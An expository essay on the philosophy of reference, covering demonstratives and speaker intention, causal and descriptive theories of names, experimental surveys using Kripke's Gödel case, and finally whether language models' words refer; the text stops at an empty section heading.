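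*The Semantic Insignificance of Referential Intentions* (Bozickovic, 2001) raises a more serious difficulty by arguing that the speaker's intention does not independently help determine the referent. Suppose a man intends to refer to "the dog I am pointing at". He can have this intention only if he believes his gesture already singles out a dog. Otherwise he would just be flexing his arm. If he means to point at Fido but points at Spot, the intention picks out Spot only because the gesture does. Bozickovic concludes that the referent depends on the words, the gesture and whatever else makes a thing stand out, including the topic of the conversation and the rest of the sentence.

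That seems right about Fido and Spot, but a gesture often fails to single out one thing. Bozickovic considers two dogs curled up together. The speaker says, "That dog needs to be vaccinated," thinking of Fido, and the hearer takes him to mean Spot. When the hearer asks which dog he meant, the speaker will point more carefully. Bozickovic says the more careful pointing only provides a better cue and does not make the earlier intention determine anything. However, we would ordinarily say that the speaker had been talking about Fido from the start. Bozickovic's own remark about flexing an arm also gives intentions some importance, since an arm movement counts as pointing only if someone means it that way.

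In another of Seltzer's cases, he reaches for a mug on his friend's desk, and the friend says, "Be careful, that's hot." Seltzer pulls his hand back. The friend explains that he meant the coffee, and that the mug is safe to pick up. Pointing or glancing couldn't have shown which one the friend meant, because the coffee was inside the mug.

### What a reasonable hearer would recognize

Jeffrey King's account gives both the intention and the public cues a part. King is interested in expressions whose meaning needs some supplement before they have a value in a context, and "that" is his central example. On his view, "that" stands for a thing if two conditions hold:

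- the speaker intends it to stand for that thing
- a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer, who knew what the people talking take for granted, would recognize this intention

The hearer is hypothetical, so the word keeps its referent even when the actual audience isn't paying attention. The table compares this account with two simpler ones, one in which the word refers to whatever the speaker has in mind and one in which the gesture alone determines the referent.

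| What happens | What the speaker has in mind | What the gesture picks out | What "that" or "these" stands for on King's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker points behind him at the wall. | Carnap's picture | Agnew's picture | Agnew's picture, if his intention to talk about the picture behind him counts; otherwise nothing |
| The woman grabs the wrong keys. | Her own keys | Her officemate's keys | Her officemate's keys, if her intention to talk about the keys in her hand counts; otherwise nothing |
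| The friend warns that "that" is hot. | The coffee | The mug and the coffee equally | The coffee, if a reasonable hearer would have realized; otherwise nothing |
| The speaker nods at two dogs curled up together. | Fido | Both dogs equally | Nothing |

King's account handles the coffee and dog cases well. If a hearer could not have worked out from the situation which dog the man had in mind, it is reasonable to say that the man was talking about Fido but that his words "that dog" had no referent. The mistakes about the picture and the keys are harder because each speaker has two intentions that pick out different things, and we have to know which one to test. So King needs something like Bach's distinction between intentions that the speaker means the audience to recognize and beliefs that happen to accompany them.

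Nevertheless, Bach thinks that only the speaker refers with "that", while King thinks that the word itself gets a value in the context. King answers Bach in *Kent Bach on Speaker Intentions and Context*. The examples of pointing do little to decide between them. The example of the officemate's keys does count against the view that intention alone is enough, and the coffee example counts against the view that the gesture alone is enough. Both examples also give the conventional view less support than the word "I" does, because the convention for "that" leaves so much to be settled on each occasion.

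### Humpty Dumpty and the limits of intention

Donnellan held that a guest can refer to a man drinking water as "the man drinking a martini". In 1968, Alfred MacKay asked him what, in that case, she could *not* refer to with those words. He thought Donnellan had given speakers Humpty Dumpty's freedom to make words mean whatever they choose.

Donnellan replied in print the same year that intentions depend on expectations, much as Harris later argued. The guest has good reason to expect that her friends will think of the man with the glass, but Humpty Dumpty has no such reason to expect that Alice will understand him. Donnellan ended his paper by joking that if he concluded "There's glory for you", he might be guilty of arrogance, but his readers would understand him. After an exchange about Humpty Dumpty, he could reasonably use "glory" to mean a nice knock-down argument.

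Bach gives a similar answer for pointing. Seltzer quotes him as denying that "one could utter any old thing and gesture in any old way" and still refer to whatever one has in mind. A speaker decides what to refer to and then looks for an expression that will let the audience identify it, given what they can all see and already know.

Donnellan's joke shows that this shared background may have been established only a few pages earlier, and that it can let a writer use a word in a sense no dictionary gives. Speakers can intend only what their audience can be expected to work out, and using words with their established meanings is the most reliable way to satisfy that condition, but not the only one.

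Under Kripke's stricter definition, a speaker can refer only to what he believes to be the semantic referent. Humpty Dumpty therefore fails to refer with "glory", because he does not believe the word ordinarily has the meaning he gives it. This keeps intention close to convention, but it would also mean that the visitor who calls a usurper "the king" fails to refer to him, even though she is easy to understand.

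### Passing on a name

A speaker who uses a name often has little in mind that could conflict with what the name refers to. In Kripke's picture, which Pepp (2016) quotes at length in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, a baby's parents call him by a name and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". Someone who heard of Feynman in the market place, and has forgotten from whom, can therefore still use the name to talk about him.

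The speaker's beliefs may also be false. Someone who thinks of Columbus as the first man to realize that the earth is round is still talking about Columbus, not about whichever ancient thinker realized it first. Kripke made the same point with a more elaborate case about the logician Kurt Gödel, which experimenters later presented to ordinary speakers. Donnellan imagined a child who meets a man called Tom at his parents' party and afterwards remembers only that Tom was a man at one of their parties. Many men fit that description, but when the child says "Tom" he means the one he met.

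Strawson had proposed in 1959 that speakers can borrow better descriptions from other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means a group can use a name as long as the descriptions its experts associate with it are mostly true of a single thing. This handles the Feynman case, since physicists know a great deal about him. But ordinary speakers then have no special knowledge of whom they are talking about, and it is unclear why we should ask *them* which Boris they meant. The proposal would also fail if the experts shared a mistake like the one about Columbus.

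The causal theory explains these cases by the chain of speakers that leads back to the naming, without using descriptions. Kripke added that each new speaker, on learning the name, must intend to use it with the same referent as the person they heard it from. The new speaker does not have to know what that referent is.

This condition requires an intention at every link of the chain, so the theory is not just about the history of a sound. But the intention is modest. The person in the market place intends to use the name as others do, without singling out Feynman and attaching the name to him herself. Her remark is about Feynman because of how others have used the name. Of these examples, this one supports the conventional view most clearly.

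### Why "Napoleon" can be a hedgehog

The condition also explains how a name can acquire another bearer. The woman who calls the hedgehog in her garden "Napoleon" did not invent the word. She got it through a chain of speakers that leads back to the French general, and she may have chosen it because the animal surveys the garden so imperiously. If a causal connection with earlier uses were enough, she would be talking about the general whenever she called the hedgehog in for its supper. (In Kripke's own version the animal was a pet aardvark.)

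She is talking about the hedgehog because she did not intend to keep the name's old referent. She meant to name the animal, and in naming it she began a new use of the name.

From then on the woman can use "Napoleon" in two ways. If she says "Napoleon was short", the sound of the name doesn't show whether she is discussing French history or her garden. Something about her on that occasion has to connect the remark with one use or the other, and her intention is the obvious candidate. But once the use is settled, she doesn't also have to determine what the name refers to. If she intends to use the name as historians do, she refers to the general even if most of what she believes about him is false.

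### Madagascar

Gareth Evans objected in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973) that a name can change its referent even though everyone who passes it on intends to keep it. His example was "Madagascar", and his source was Isaac Taylor's *Names and their History* (1898). According to Taylor, Marco Polo misunderstood a report by Malay or Arab sailors, and his mistake transferred a corrupted name for part of the African mainland to the island. If Polo intended to use the name as the sailors did, and later Europeans intended to use it as Polo did, then Kripke's conditions seem to imply that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland, even though it plainly refers to the island.

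Polo never visited Madagascar. His book already describes it as a great island, but one with many elephants and camels, which do not live there. Henry Yule, the Victorian editor of Polo's travels, concluded that Polo had mixed up reports of the island with reports of Mogadishu, a port on the Somali coast. So Polo seems to have confused two places, and may not have taken a name that clearly belonged to one and applied it to the other. Portuguese sailors who reached the island in 1500 called it São Lourenço, and Polo's name prevailed only later.

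A defender of Kripke could reply that Polo may have unknowingly introduced a new name for an island he had heard about, and that the sailors' word was only its source. No one can now recover his intentions well enough to rule this out. Evans's argument needs Polo to have been continuing the old use, so the Madagascar case is weaker evidence than philosophers usually assume.

Evans also gave an invented example that avoids the problem. Two mothers name their newborns, and a nurse then accidentally switches the babies. Nobody finds out. Fifty years later everyone calls one of the men Jack, although that name was first given to the other baby. All his friends intend to use the name as they learned it, and it would be absurd to tell them that they have been talking about a stranger.

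Kripke accepted that cases like Madagascar were a problem for his first account. He suggested in 1980 that a present intention to refer to the island can override the distant link with earlier speakers, since people use names mainly to communicate with each other. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information its users associate with it. Most of what Jack's friends believe about "Jack" comes from the man they know, so the name refers to him. Devitt held that people attach a name to its bearer again whenever they use it in the bearer's presence, and that over the years these later occasions outweigh the original naming.

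On all three proposals, speakers' later dealings with a thing can affect what its name refers to. The proposals also help explain the difference between Jack and Jones. Two people who mistake Smith for Jones one afternoon do not change what "Jones" refers to, because they and their neighbors otherwise still use the name for Jones. If the whole town had made the same mistake every day for fifty years, "Jones" would refer to Smith. Repeated speaker's reference can therefore give a name a new semantic referent. This favors the speaker view as an account of how conventions begin and change, though the conventional view better explains how a newcomer to the town uses the names she finds there.

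### Pepp's objection to naming practices

Some philosophers think the practice of using a name can determine its referent independently of the speaker's thoughts. Pepp objects that they have not explained what makes a particular utterance part of one practice rather than another.

Bianchi holds that when a person repeats an earlier utterance of a name, the new utterance refers to what the earlier one did, and so on back to the introduction of the name. Pepp asks us to imagine a woman who talks by playing back recordings of other people's words. One of her recordings is of someone saying "Bianchi" about the bicycle company. If she plays it by accident, perhaps the sound still refers to the company. But if she plays it to talk about Bianchi the philosopher, she is talking about the philosopher, wherever the recording came from and whether or not she knows its source.

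Pepp concludes from this that copying the sound does not give the new utterance even a provisional referent that the woman's intention must override. In her view, once someone uses the recording to refer, its previous referent is irrelevant. She contrasts ordinary talk with the children's game of telephone, where each child tries to pass on a whispered name unchanged. The last child's whisper might inherit the referent of the first child's, because the children are trying to behave like playback devices. If they were gossiping about the person, their utterances would come from their own thoughts.

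In Howard Wettstein's version of the practice view, which does not depend on copying, names are like numbers that a society might assign to people at birth. Anyone who utters a person's number refers to that person simply because the number is theirs. Pepp tests this with a lecturer who makes up the name "Peter Jacobsen" and announces a phone call for him to see whether anyone in the hall has that name. One man does and comes forward. Pepp denies that the announcement was about him before he stood up. She compares the lecturer to a foreigner in Britain who absent-mindedly holds up two fingers with the palm inward. People will take offense, but in her view the foreigner has not joined the practice of insulting them. Wettstein seems to agree about made-up names, since he requires a speaker to acquire a name "in some usual way". But the usual way is to hear it from someone else, so his view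 again relies on the chain of speakers he hoped to do without.

Genoveva Martí connects the speaker to the practice in a different way. Suppose the inhabitants of one part of Ireland make sure that each town always has exactly one man called Patrick O'Grady. A stranger who knows the custom walks into a pub there and says, "I am looking for Patrick O'Grady." Martí thinks the stranger refers to the local man at once, even without having heard of him in particular. Pepp suspects that the stranger is using a description, roughly "the man in this town called Patrick O'Grady". To rule this out, Pepp changes the case so that the stranger wrongly believes Patrick O'Grady is a fictional patron of each town. If the stranger still refers to the real man, it must be because she knows which local practice she is joining. But ordinary speakers often can't identify a practice in this way. There are many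 people called Feynman, and someone who has half forgotten several conversations may have no description that distinguishes the practice of talking about the physicist from the others.

Pepp thinks that an ordinary utterance of a name refers to a thing because the speaker's thought of that thing produced the utterance. She thinks this holds even for a person who hears "Cicero" for the first time and asks who Cicero was, because that person is already thinking of Cicero, if only that she has never heard of him. As evidence, Pepp imagines that the person forgets the name. Much later, the person has a nagging feeling that she wanted to look into something, and says, "That is something I wanted to ask about." Pepp thinks "that" refers to Cicero, although the speaker can no longer use his name and may have no description that picks him out.

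The cases of the recordings and the lecturer show that sounding like part of a practice is not enough, but a conventional theorist can accept this. If we count names as Kaplan does, there are two names pronounced "Bianchi", and the woman with the recordings uses the philosopher's. The theorist must then admit, as in the hedgehog case, that something about her determines which name she is using. But once she has selected the name, the practice still determines its referent.

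Pepp's argument from forgetting is more ambitious and less secure. If the woman can think of Cicero without his name, her thought no longer depends on the name. But she came to think of him only because somebody used "Cicero" in her hearing, and that person was relying on two thousand years of talk about the man. Pepp accepts that naming practices cause people to think about Cicero, and denies only that they make the utterance refer. To defend this distinction, she needs to explain what makes the new thought a thought about Cicero without appealing to the referent of the word, and she acknowledges that the paper does not fully explain this.

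Pepp is more persuasive about a case of Martí's in which a newcomer is confused from the start. A woman enters a room as a man is leaving, overhears the others using an unfamiliar name, and wrongly assumes that they are talking about him. She then uses the name herself. Martí says that the woman refers to the person the others have been discussing, although she intends to refer to the man who left. Pepp finds it unclear whom the woman or her words refer to, and whether she has joined the others' practice of using the name at all.

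The two people watching Smith had used "Jones" for Jones before that afternoon, so the name already had a settled referent in their speech. The newcomer had never used it before. She picked it up from people who were talking about one person and immediately used it to express a belief about another. If someone corrects her, she will probably start using the name as the others do, but that doesn't settle whom she was talking about before.

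## Surveys and experiments with ordinary speakers

Philosophers judged the cases of Columbus, Jack and the overheard name by asking themselves what they would say. Since 2004, experimenters have put similar cases to people with no training in philosophy. They have most often used Kripke's story about Gödel.

### Gödel and Schmidt

Kurt Gödel is famous for proving the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no workable set of axioms can prove every truth about the whole numbers). Many people who have heard of him know nothing else about him. Kripke asks us to suppose that a man called Schmidt did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. If a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it, then in this case people who say "Gödel" have been talking about Schmidt, which Kripke firmly denies.

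The story tests the description theory against the causal theory well, because the name refers to a different man on each theory. It is less useful for deciding between the conventional view and the speaker view. On the conventional view, the name belongs to Gödel and people who use it refer to him. A defender of the speaker view can agree, as long as these people intend to talk about the man their teachers called "Gödel". Only someone who thinks they identify the man purely as the person who proved the theorem has to say that they mean Schmidt.

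### Students in New Jersey and Hong Kong

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, suspected that Kripke's reaction was less widely shared than philosophers assumed. Psychologists had reported that East Asians tend more to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. The four authors therefore predicted that Westerners would be more likely than East Asians to agree with the causal theory.

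They gave four short stories in English to 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, which teaches in English. In one story, John learned in college that Gödel proved the theorem and has heard nothing else about him. After describing what Schmidt did, they asked whether John is talking, when he uses the name "Gödel", about the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed credit for it.

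Two of the stories followed this pattern, and students scored a point each time they chose the man who took the credit. The Western students averaged 1.13 points out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63. The other two stories followed Kripke's example of Jonah, in which the legend grew up around a real man but nobody did any of the things the Bible says Jonah did. The description theory implies that "Jonah" then refers to nobody, while Kripke thinks it refers to that man. On these stories the Western students averaged 1.23 and the Chinese students 1.32, which was not a significant difference. "Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style" suggests that members of both groups might have been reluctant to say that a speaker was not talking about anyone.

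The authors did not claim to have shown that attention to causes explains the two groups' different answers about Gödel, and they acknowledged that the groups may have understood the question differently. The American students averaged 1.13 out of 2, which means they agreed with Kripke only a little more than half the time.

In *What is in a name*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for the same cultural difference in young children. Children may find it hard to reason about what might have been, or about words, so the researchers designed a task that required neither. They report that the difference is already present in childhood.

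Researchers have since pooled 13 studies of this kind, with 4,691 participants. In close repetitions of the original Gödel question, about 55% of Westerners and 36% of East Asians gave the answer that fits the causal theory. When the pool included the Jonah stories and reworded questions, the figures were 58% and 50%. Results varied so much between studies that a new one could easily find no difference between Westerners and East Asians. No feature of the experiments consistently explained this variation.

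Disagreement within each cultural group is a bigger problem for a theory of reference than the difference between the groups, though the difference has attracted the most attention. If 55% of Westerners choose Gödel, two Westerners picked at random are almost as likely to disagree as to agree, even though they are supposed to share a language in which the name has one referent.

### Whose reference the question asks about

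One possible explanation is that participants were answering different questions. Kirk Ludwig and Max Deutsch objected that "Who is John talking about?" can be read as asking either whom John means or whom the name stands for. In Kripke's example of the man raking leaves, people would naturally say that the neighbors are talking about Smith, although they call him "Jones". Likewise, a student who says that John is talking about Schmidt may think only that John wants to talk about whoever proved the theorem. That answer would not support the description theory, because "Gödel" could still be Gödel's name.

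The original question makes this worse because it doesn't give a specific remark by John. If he said "Gödel must have been brilliant", we could easily take him to be praising whoever proved the theorem. If he said "Gödel is buried in Princeton", we would more likely think he meant the man with that name.

Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood (2011) identified another ambiguity in the question, over whether it was about whom John *thinks* he is talking about or whom he is really talking about. Devitt and Porot (2018) report in *The Reference of Proper Names* that Sytsma and Livengood asked 73 people who had answered the question how they had understood it, and 44 said it was about whom John thinks he is talking about. Only 39.4% of Sytsma and Livengood's participants chose Gödel with the original wording, but 73.8% did when the wording was changed to make clear that the question was about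 whom the participants themselves took John to be talking about. In the pooled data, this rewording raised the proportion choosing Gödel among both Westerners and East Asians and narrowed the gap between them, although few studies have used it.

Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch addressed the first ambiguity in 2015 by asking participants whom John is actually talking about, regardless of whom he might intend to be talking about. The difference between the American and Chinese participants remained, so confusion between the speaker's referent and the name's referent probably does not explain the whole cultural difference.

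Devitt and Porot left John out and asked, "Who does the name … refer to?" They used a story in which an astronomer called Tsu Ch'ung Chih stole the discovery for which he is famous. Of 20 American participants, 80% said that the name referred to the thief, as did 90% of another 30. But in an earlier pilot study with almost the same question, only 53% gave that answer. After the pilot, Devitt and Porot added a few words to the question and slightly changed the sentence that introduces the astronomer. They cannot explain why this made such a difference, and they regard it as further evidence that answers to such questions are unreliable.

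### Using the name instead of judging it

Genoveva Martí and Devitt had a more basic objection to these surveys. Speakers' skill at using names doesn't make them good at saying what names refer to, just as people can ride bicycles well without knowing how they stay upright. Martí suggested a different ending to the story, in which someone exposes the fraud, John exclaims that Gödel was a thief and a liar, and the experimenter asks participants what they think of John's reaction. A participant who answers "He's right, Gödel was a thief" has used the name for the man who took the manuscript, without expressing an opinion about reference.

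Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly De Blanc (2009) replied with a study in India, Mongolia and France. In the story they used, a student called Ivy has heard only that Tsu Ch'ung Chih discovered the exact times of the solstices, but he did not. Ivy says, "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer," and participants decide whether this is true. About a third said it was true, which is the answer the description theory predicts. Answers to this question varied as much as answers to the direct question of whom Ivy was talking about.

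Martí thought that asking people whether a remark is true still made them reflect on somebody else's words. Devitt and Porot disagree, because calling a remark true is making the same claim oneself. They admit that the task is an imperfect test of usage, since it supplies the sentence. Another difficulty is that the speaker's referent can affect judgments of truth as well as answers to direct questions. A participant may say "true" because Ivy, the speaker, obviously wants to praise whoever made the discovery, and that person was a great astronomer.

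For their own main test, Devitt and Porot asked participants to write something. They recruited 256 people online, excluded 41 who failed an attention check, and gave each person one story and one question. Their story says that students in Hong Kong hear about "a man called 'Tsu Ch'ung Chih'" and then refers to him only in phrases such as "that man", because using the name would already have treated it as the thief's. One question asked for participants' opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Of the 20 people who got it, 19 wrote something that fits the causal theory, such as a criticism of his dishonesty.

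A second story concerned Ambiorix, a leader of the Gauls whose famous battles turn out to be legends. When participants wrote what history books should now say about him, all 14 who gave usable answers treated him as a real person, although the authors discarded eight other answers as unclear. Judgments of truth gave similar results, except that only 67% rejected the statement that Ambiorix was "a legendary person who did not really exist". The authors suspected that "legendary" had confused people, and when they removed the word, 81% rejected the statement.

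These results are more uniform than the earlier ones, but the description theory might also explain them. By the end of the story, participants know that Tsu Ch'ung Chih stole a discovery. If they associate his name with the description "the man who stole the discovery", the description theory also predicts that they will call him a thief. Devitt and Porot tried to rule this out by asking 27 people what they would say about Tsu Ch'ung Chih to someone from Hong Kong, who would know only the official story. Of the 19 usable answers, 89% fitted the causal theory. This makes the alternative explanation less plausible, but a person who tells a Hong Konger that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief may still be relying on what the experimenters said about him.

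### The painter and the city

Domaneschi, Vignolo and Di Paola (2017), in *Testing the causal theory of reference*, point out that studies of usage still have to distinguish what a name refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. A theory of what a name refers to predicts how people will use the name only when they are using it for its own referent.

For their first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 30 Italian students into two groups. In one story, the students imagined that they were detectives. A client wants to find the painter of *The Woman on the Beach*, the young Marco Salvi, but the detective discovers that an old man called Eugenio Marini painted it. The students then chose whom they would look for if someone asked them to find "the painter of *The Woman on the Beach*, Mr. Marco Salvi". In this and similar stories, the first group chose a picture of the person named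 58% of the time and a picture of the person who fitted the description 27% of the time. Otherwise, they chose a covered box that stood for both or neither.

The second group got the same stories with a reason for the search, such as that the client wanted a similar painting. They showed the opposite preference, choosing the bearer 17% of the time and the person who fitted the description 67% of the time. A client who wants a similar painting needs the painter, whatever he is called, so these choices give little reason to think that "Marco Salvi" has become a name for Marini.

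The second experiment, with 61 participants, added a step to separate such choices from real differences over the name. In one story, the Swedish city of Yalmo is known as the place of a 99-day battle that actually took place on the nearby island of Grund. Participants chose a picture to show where they would go if asked to visit "Yalmo, the place of the 99-days battle", and then chose the name they would use to say where they had been.

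| Place chosen | Name used afterwards | What Domaneschi and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| The city | Yalmo | The participant took "Yalmo" to refer to the city, as the causal theory predicts. |
| The city | Grund | The participant misunderstood the story. |
| The island | Yalmo | The participant took "Yalmo" to refer to the island, as the description theory predicts. |
| The island | Grund | The participant thought the request was about the island, but did not take "Yalmo" to be its name. |

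With names of people, the most common response was to choose the bearer and use the bearer's name. With names of places, it was to choose the place that fitted the description and call it by its own name, as in the last row. Relatively few responses to either kind of name matched the third row. People asked to go to the site of a battle apparently assume that the speaker cares more about the battle than about the name.

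This is better evidence than a single question would give that people can follow what a speaker wants without changing what the name refers to. But the last step is rather easy, because participants have already learned from the story that the island is called Grund, and it would be odd to come back from there and say they had been to Yalmo.

### Stories about tools and games

In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Toorman and Haukioja suspect that such stories do not test theories of names. Participants might call Gödel a thief because the narrator has just told them that he stole something. To check, the two philosophers rewrote the stories with words for tools and games, since they think a tool's function or a game's rules, not a causal history, determine what such a word applies to. In one story, students in Hong Kong learn that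 a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but these instruments actually measure the spectrum of light. Participants then judge whether a magnometer is an instrument that can be used to measure the spectrum of light.

In the larger of their first two experiments, they recruited 1,193 British participants, excluded 150 who failed an attention check, and gave each person one story. The table shows the percentage of answers that would usually count in favor of the causal theory.

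| Original story and task | Name | Tool | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel: whom is John talking about? | 74 | 49 | 31 |
| Li and colleagues' story of a dog race | 75 | 61 | 71 |
| Ambiorix: "did not really exist" | 71 | 82 | 76 |
| Ambiorix: "was a real historical figure" | 86 | 96 | 79 |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih: "was a great astronomer" | 95 | 67 | 61 |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih: "was a thief and a liar" | 84 | 69 | 83 |

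In ten of the twelve versions about tools and games, most participants gave the "causal" answer. Toorman and Haukioja conclude that such answers are not evidence for the causal theory of names, since people give them even about words the theory does not apply to. They do not claim to know why people answer this way.

The original Gödel story is a partial exception. Its name version drew clearly more "causal" answers than its tool and game versions, and so did the statement about the great astronomer. Toorman and Haukioja reply that the overall pattern matters more than any one story. Even if they are right, the pattern may show only that people learn words for tools from others much as they learn names. A student who has heard one false thing about magnometers can still ask what a magnometer costs, and the question will be about the instruments other people call by that name. If tool words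 and names are alike in this way, the stories would be reasonable evidence that speakers rely on their community's use of a word, though poor evidence about names in particular.

Toorman and Haukioja anticipated something like this reply and designed a third experiment to test it. In one story, Thai students learn that "sheepsy" is a game in which players cover the largest part of a field, although people introduced the word 20 years earlier for a game of collecting sheep. Participants decide which of the two games sheepsy is. This may not test the reply as stated above. A word's use can change in 20 years, as "Madagascar" shows, so someone who thinks the community's use determines what "sheepsy" refers to could give either answer.

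### Agreeing on a description

Surveys show how people judge or repeat a name that already has a use. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied what people do when there is no established name. They were interested in speaker's reference, not in what phrases mean. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, describe the older assumption that a speaker refers alone and in one step. On that account, a speaker who wants to refer to one of several shapes plans a phrase that fits only that shape, such as "the small circle", and then says it.

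Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that a speaker offers a phrase to refer to something, and that the speaker and listener then repair, expand or replace it until both accept that the listener has understood. Often the listener accepts by letting the conversation continue. In recorded conversations, one speaker asks, "Okay now, the small blue cap we talked about before?" and waits for the listener to say yes before explaining what to do with it. Another begins with "what's-his-name" and then remembers the name Micky Cohn. He knew that "what's-his-name" could not identify anyone, but it kept the conversation going while he searched for something better.

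In one experiment, pairs of students sat on either side of a screen. Each student had the same 12 cards, which showed abstract figures made from tangram pieces. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her cards in the same order as the director's. They could talk as much as they liked, and they repeated the task six times with different arrangements. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) quote a director who first said that a figure "resembles someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs" and then described the position of its feet. Over the six rounds, pairs came to use shorter descriptions that both accepted.

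Suppose a pair settles on "the stair climber" for one figure. The phrase works almost like a name between them, and a director who used it for another figure would be making a mistake. Defenders of the speaker view think conventions begin this way. It also resembles Lewis's account of convention, since each partner has reason to keep using the phrase because the other does. However, the students already spoke a language in which "stairs" and "climb" had meanings. The experiment shows how a small convention can develop within a language, but not how people could refer to anything before they had a language.

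Michael Schober and Herbert Clark (1989) added listeners who heard such conversations but could not take part. The listeners identified the figures less accurately than the matchers did, although they had heard the same words. A matcher can ask what "the stair climber" means or make the director try again, and the pair accept a description based on their own understanding, not the listeners'. So even a complete record of what a speaker says may not be enough for someone else to identify what the speaker is talking about.

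Later experiments examined how far hearers take the speaker's point of view. Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2000) placed two people on opposite sides of a set of open shelves and blocked the speaker's view of some of the objects. The speaker asked for the small candle, but the hearer could also see a smaller one hidden from the speaker. Hearers often looked at the hidden candle first, and some reached for it, even though they knew the speaker could not mean it. Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell (2003) found that what the speaker could see affected hearers' interpretation from the earliest moments, although objects only the hearer could see still distracted them.

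Psychologists disagree about how quickly hearers take into account what the speaker can see, but neither side's results suggest that the speaker was asking for the candle that only the hearer could see. A hearer who reached for it had misunderstood the request. This fits King's use of an ideal hearer, who knows what both people can take for granted, better than a theory on which reference depends on the first thing an actual hearer thinks of.

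### Whether a survey can settle what a name refers to

Many philosophers deny that the Gödel surveys threaten Kripke's conclusion. In *What Kripke Should have Said*, Stanley (2008) welcomed the first survey as information about which claims in semantics are most robust. But he pointed out that the Gödel case was only one of Kripke's many arguments against the description theory. Even if everyone stopped trusting that case, we would still have to explain how people who know almost nothing about Feynman can talk about him. Deutsch and others add that Kripke gave reasons for his verdict, so the verdict never depended on how many people shared it.

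*Against Arguments from Reference*, by Mallon, Machery and colleagues, argues that philosophers should give up the common practice of using a theory of reference to argue for other conclusions, because theories of reference rest on intuitions that vary between cultures and between individuals. But if how people use names is better evidence than their intuitions, as Devitt thinks, disagreement in surveys of opinion is a much smaller problem for these theories.

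Usage matters more to reference than to zoology. Whales would be mammals even if everyone called them fish. But on the conventional view, if a whole community used "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and kept doing so after learning about the theft, the name would refer to Schmidt in that community. Evidence about usage is therefore evidence about part of what makes a name refer to someone, whereas a participant's opinion about reference is at best a report on that usage.

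Devitt and Porot consider what would follow if usage itself varied as much as survey answers do. Names might be ambiguous, or two groups within one community might follow different conventions. They find neither explanation plausible for the variation reported in 2009, and think that reference would then probably have no role in explaining what names mean. A defender of the speaker view could accept the variation more easily, by saying that different people use "Gödel" with different intentions.

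When Devitt and Porot let people write freely, however, nearly all used the name for the same man. This makes large variation in usage less likely, at least among Americans, but doesn't explain the agreement. They may have called Tsu Ch'ung Chih a thief because the name was already his, or because each of them intended to talk about the man in the story.

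## Whether the history of a language model's words gives them reference

A language model's words may refer to things without any speaker intending them to. Its output is full of names that people have used before, and many philosophers doubt that the model means anything by them.

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word or part of a word is to come next in a given text. Its developers train it by having it predict a vast amount of human writing. To produce an answer, the program adds a likely next piece to the text and repeats the calculation.

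Suppose a model produces the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Gödel proved this, so the sentence is false if "Peano" refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If the name refers to nobody, the sentence isn't wrong about anyone.

### Luke and the ants

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) compare the model's sentence with two others that look the same. In one case, ants at a picnic happen to form the pattern in the sand, much like the ant in Putnam's example, and they have not said anything. In the other, a student called Luke sends the sentence in a text message. He has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

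Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. He has read one very short article about Peano, consisting of the same false sentence, so the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He may assume that people called the man "Peano" during his lifetime, but even that could be wrong. If both mathematicians had gone by "Georg Kreisel" and got their present names only later, Luke would still be talking about Peano. As on the causal theory, his word refers to Peano because the use of the name he picked up goes back to Peano.

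Words for kinds of things seem to work similarly. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is exactly like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". Even so, our word referred to H2O and theirs to XYZ, and the only relevant difference seems to be which liquid figured in each word's history. Putnam also noticed that someone who can't tell elms from beeches says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech. Their word "beech" still refers to beeches, partly because of the word's history and partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees.

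The argument about models then goes as follows:

- Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has had no contact with him and could not tell him from Gödel.
- It does so because of the history of the name.
- A model's training text contains the same name with the same history.
- So a lack of contact with Peano does not by itself stop the model's "Peano" from referring to him.

This is a reply to people who think that a model's words cannot refer because the model receives only strings of symbols. As the ants show, the shape of a string does not determine what it refers to, but the strings in the training text come from people who used them to refer. Luke also received only a string of letters, and he did not need to know its history to refer with it.

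Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to show that a model's words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers the way Luke does. They regard models' fluency as some evidence that it does, and think models should have little trouble with ordinary inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. They leave open whether membership also requires an intention to use words as the community does, and whether a model could have such an intention. They also set aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

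Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, which he learns to use to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy can write about Peano, which is good evidence that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy has thoughts and wishes of his own, including a wish to get out. If that is why people say he refers to Peano, we can learn little from his case about a system that may have neither.

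### Inheriting reference through training

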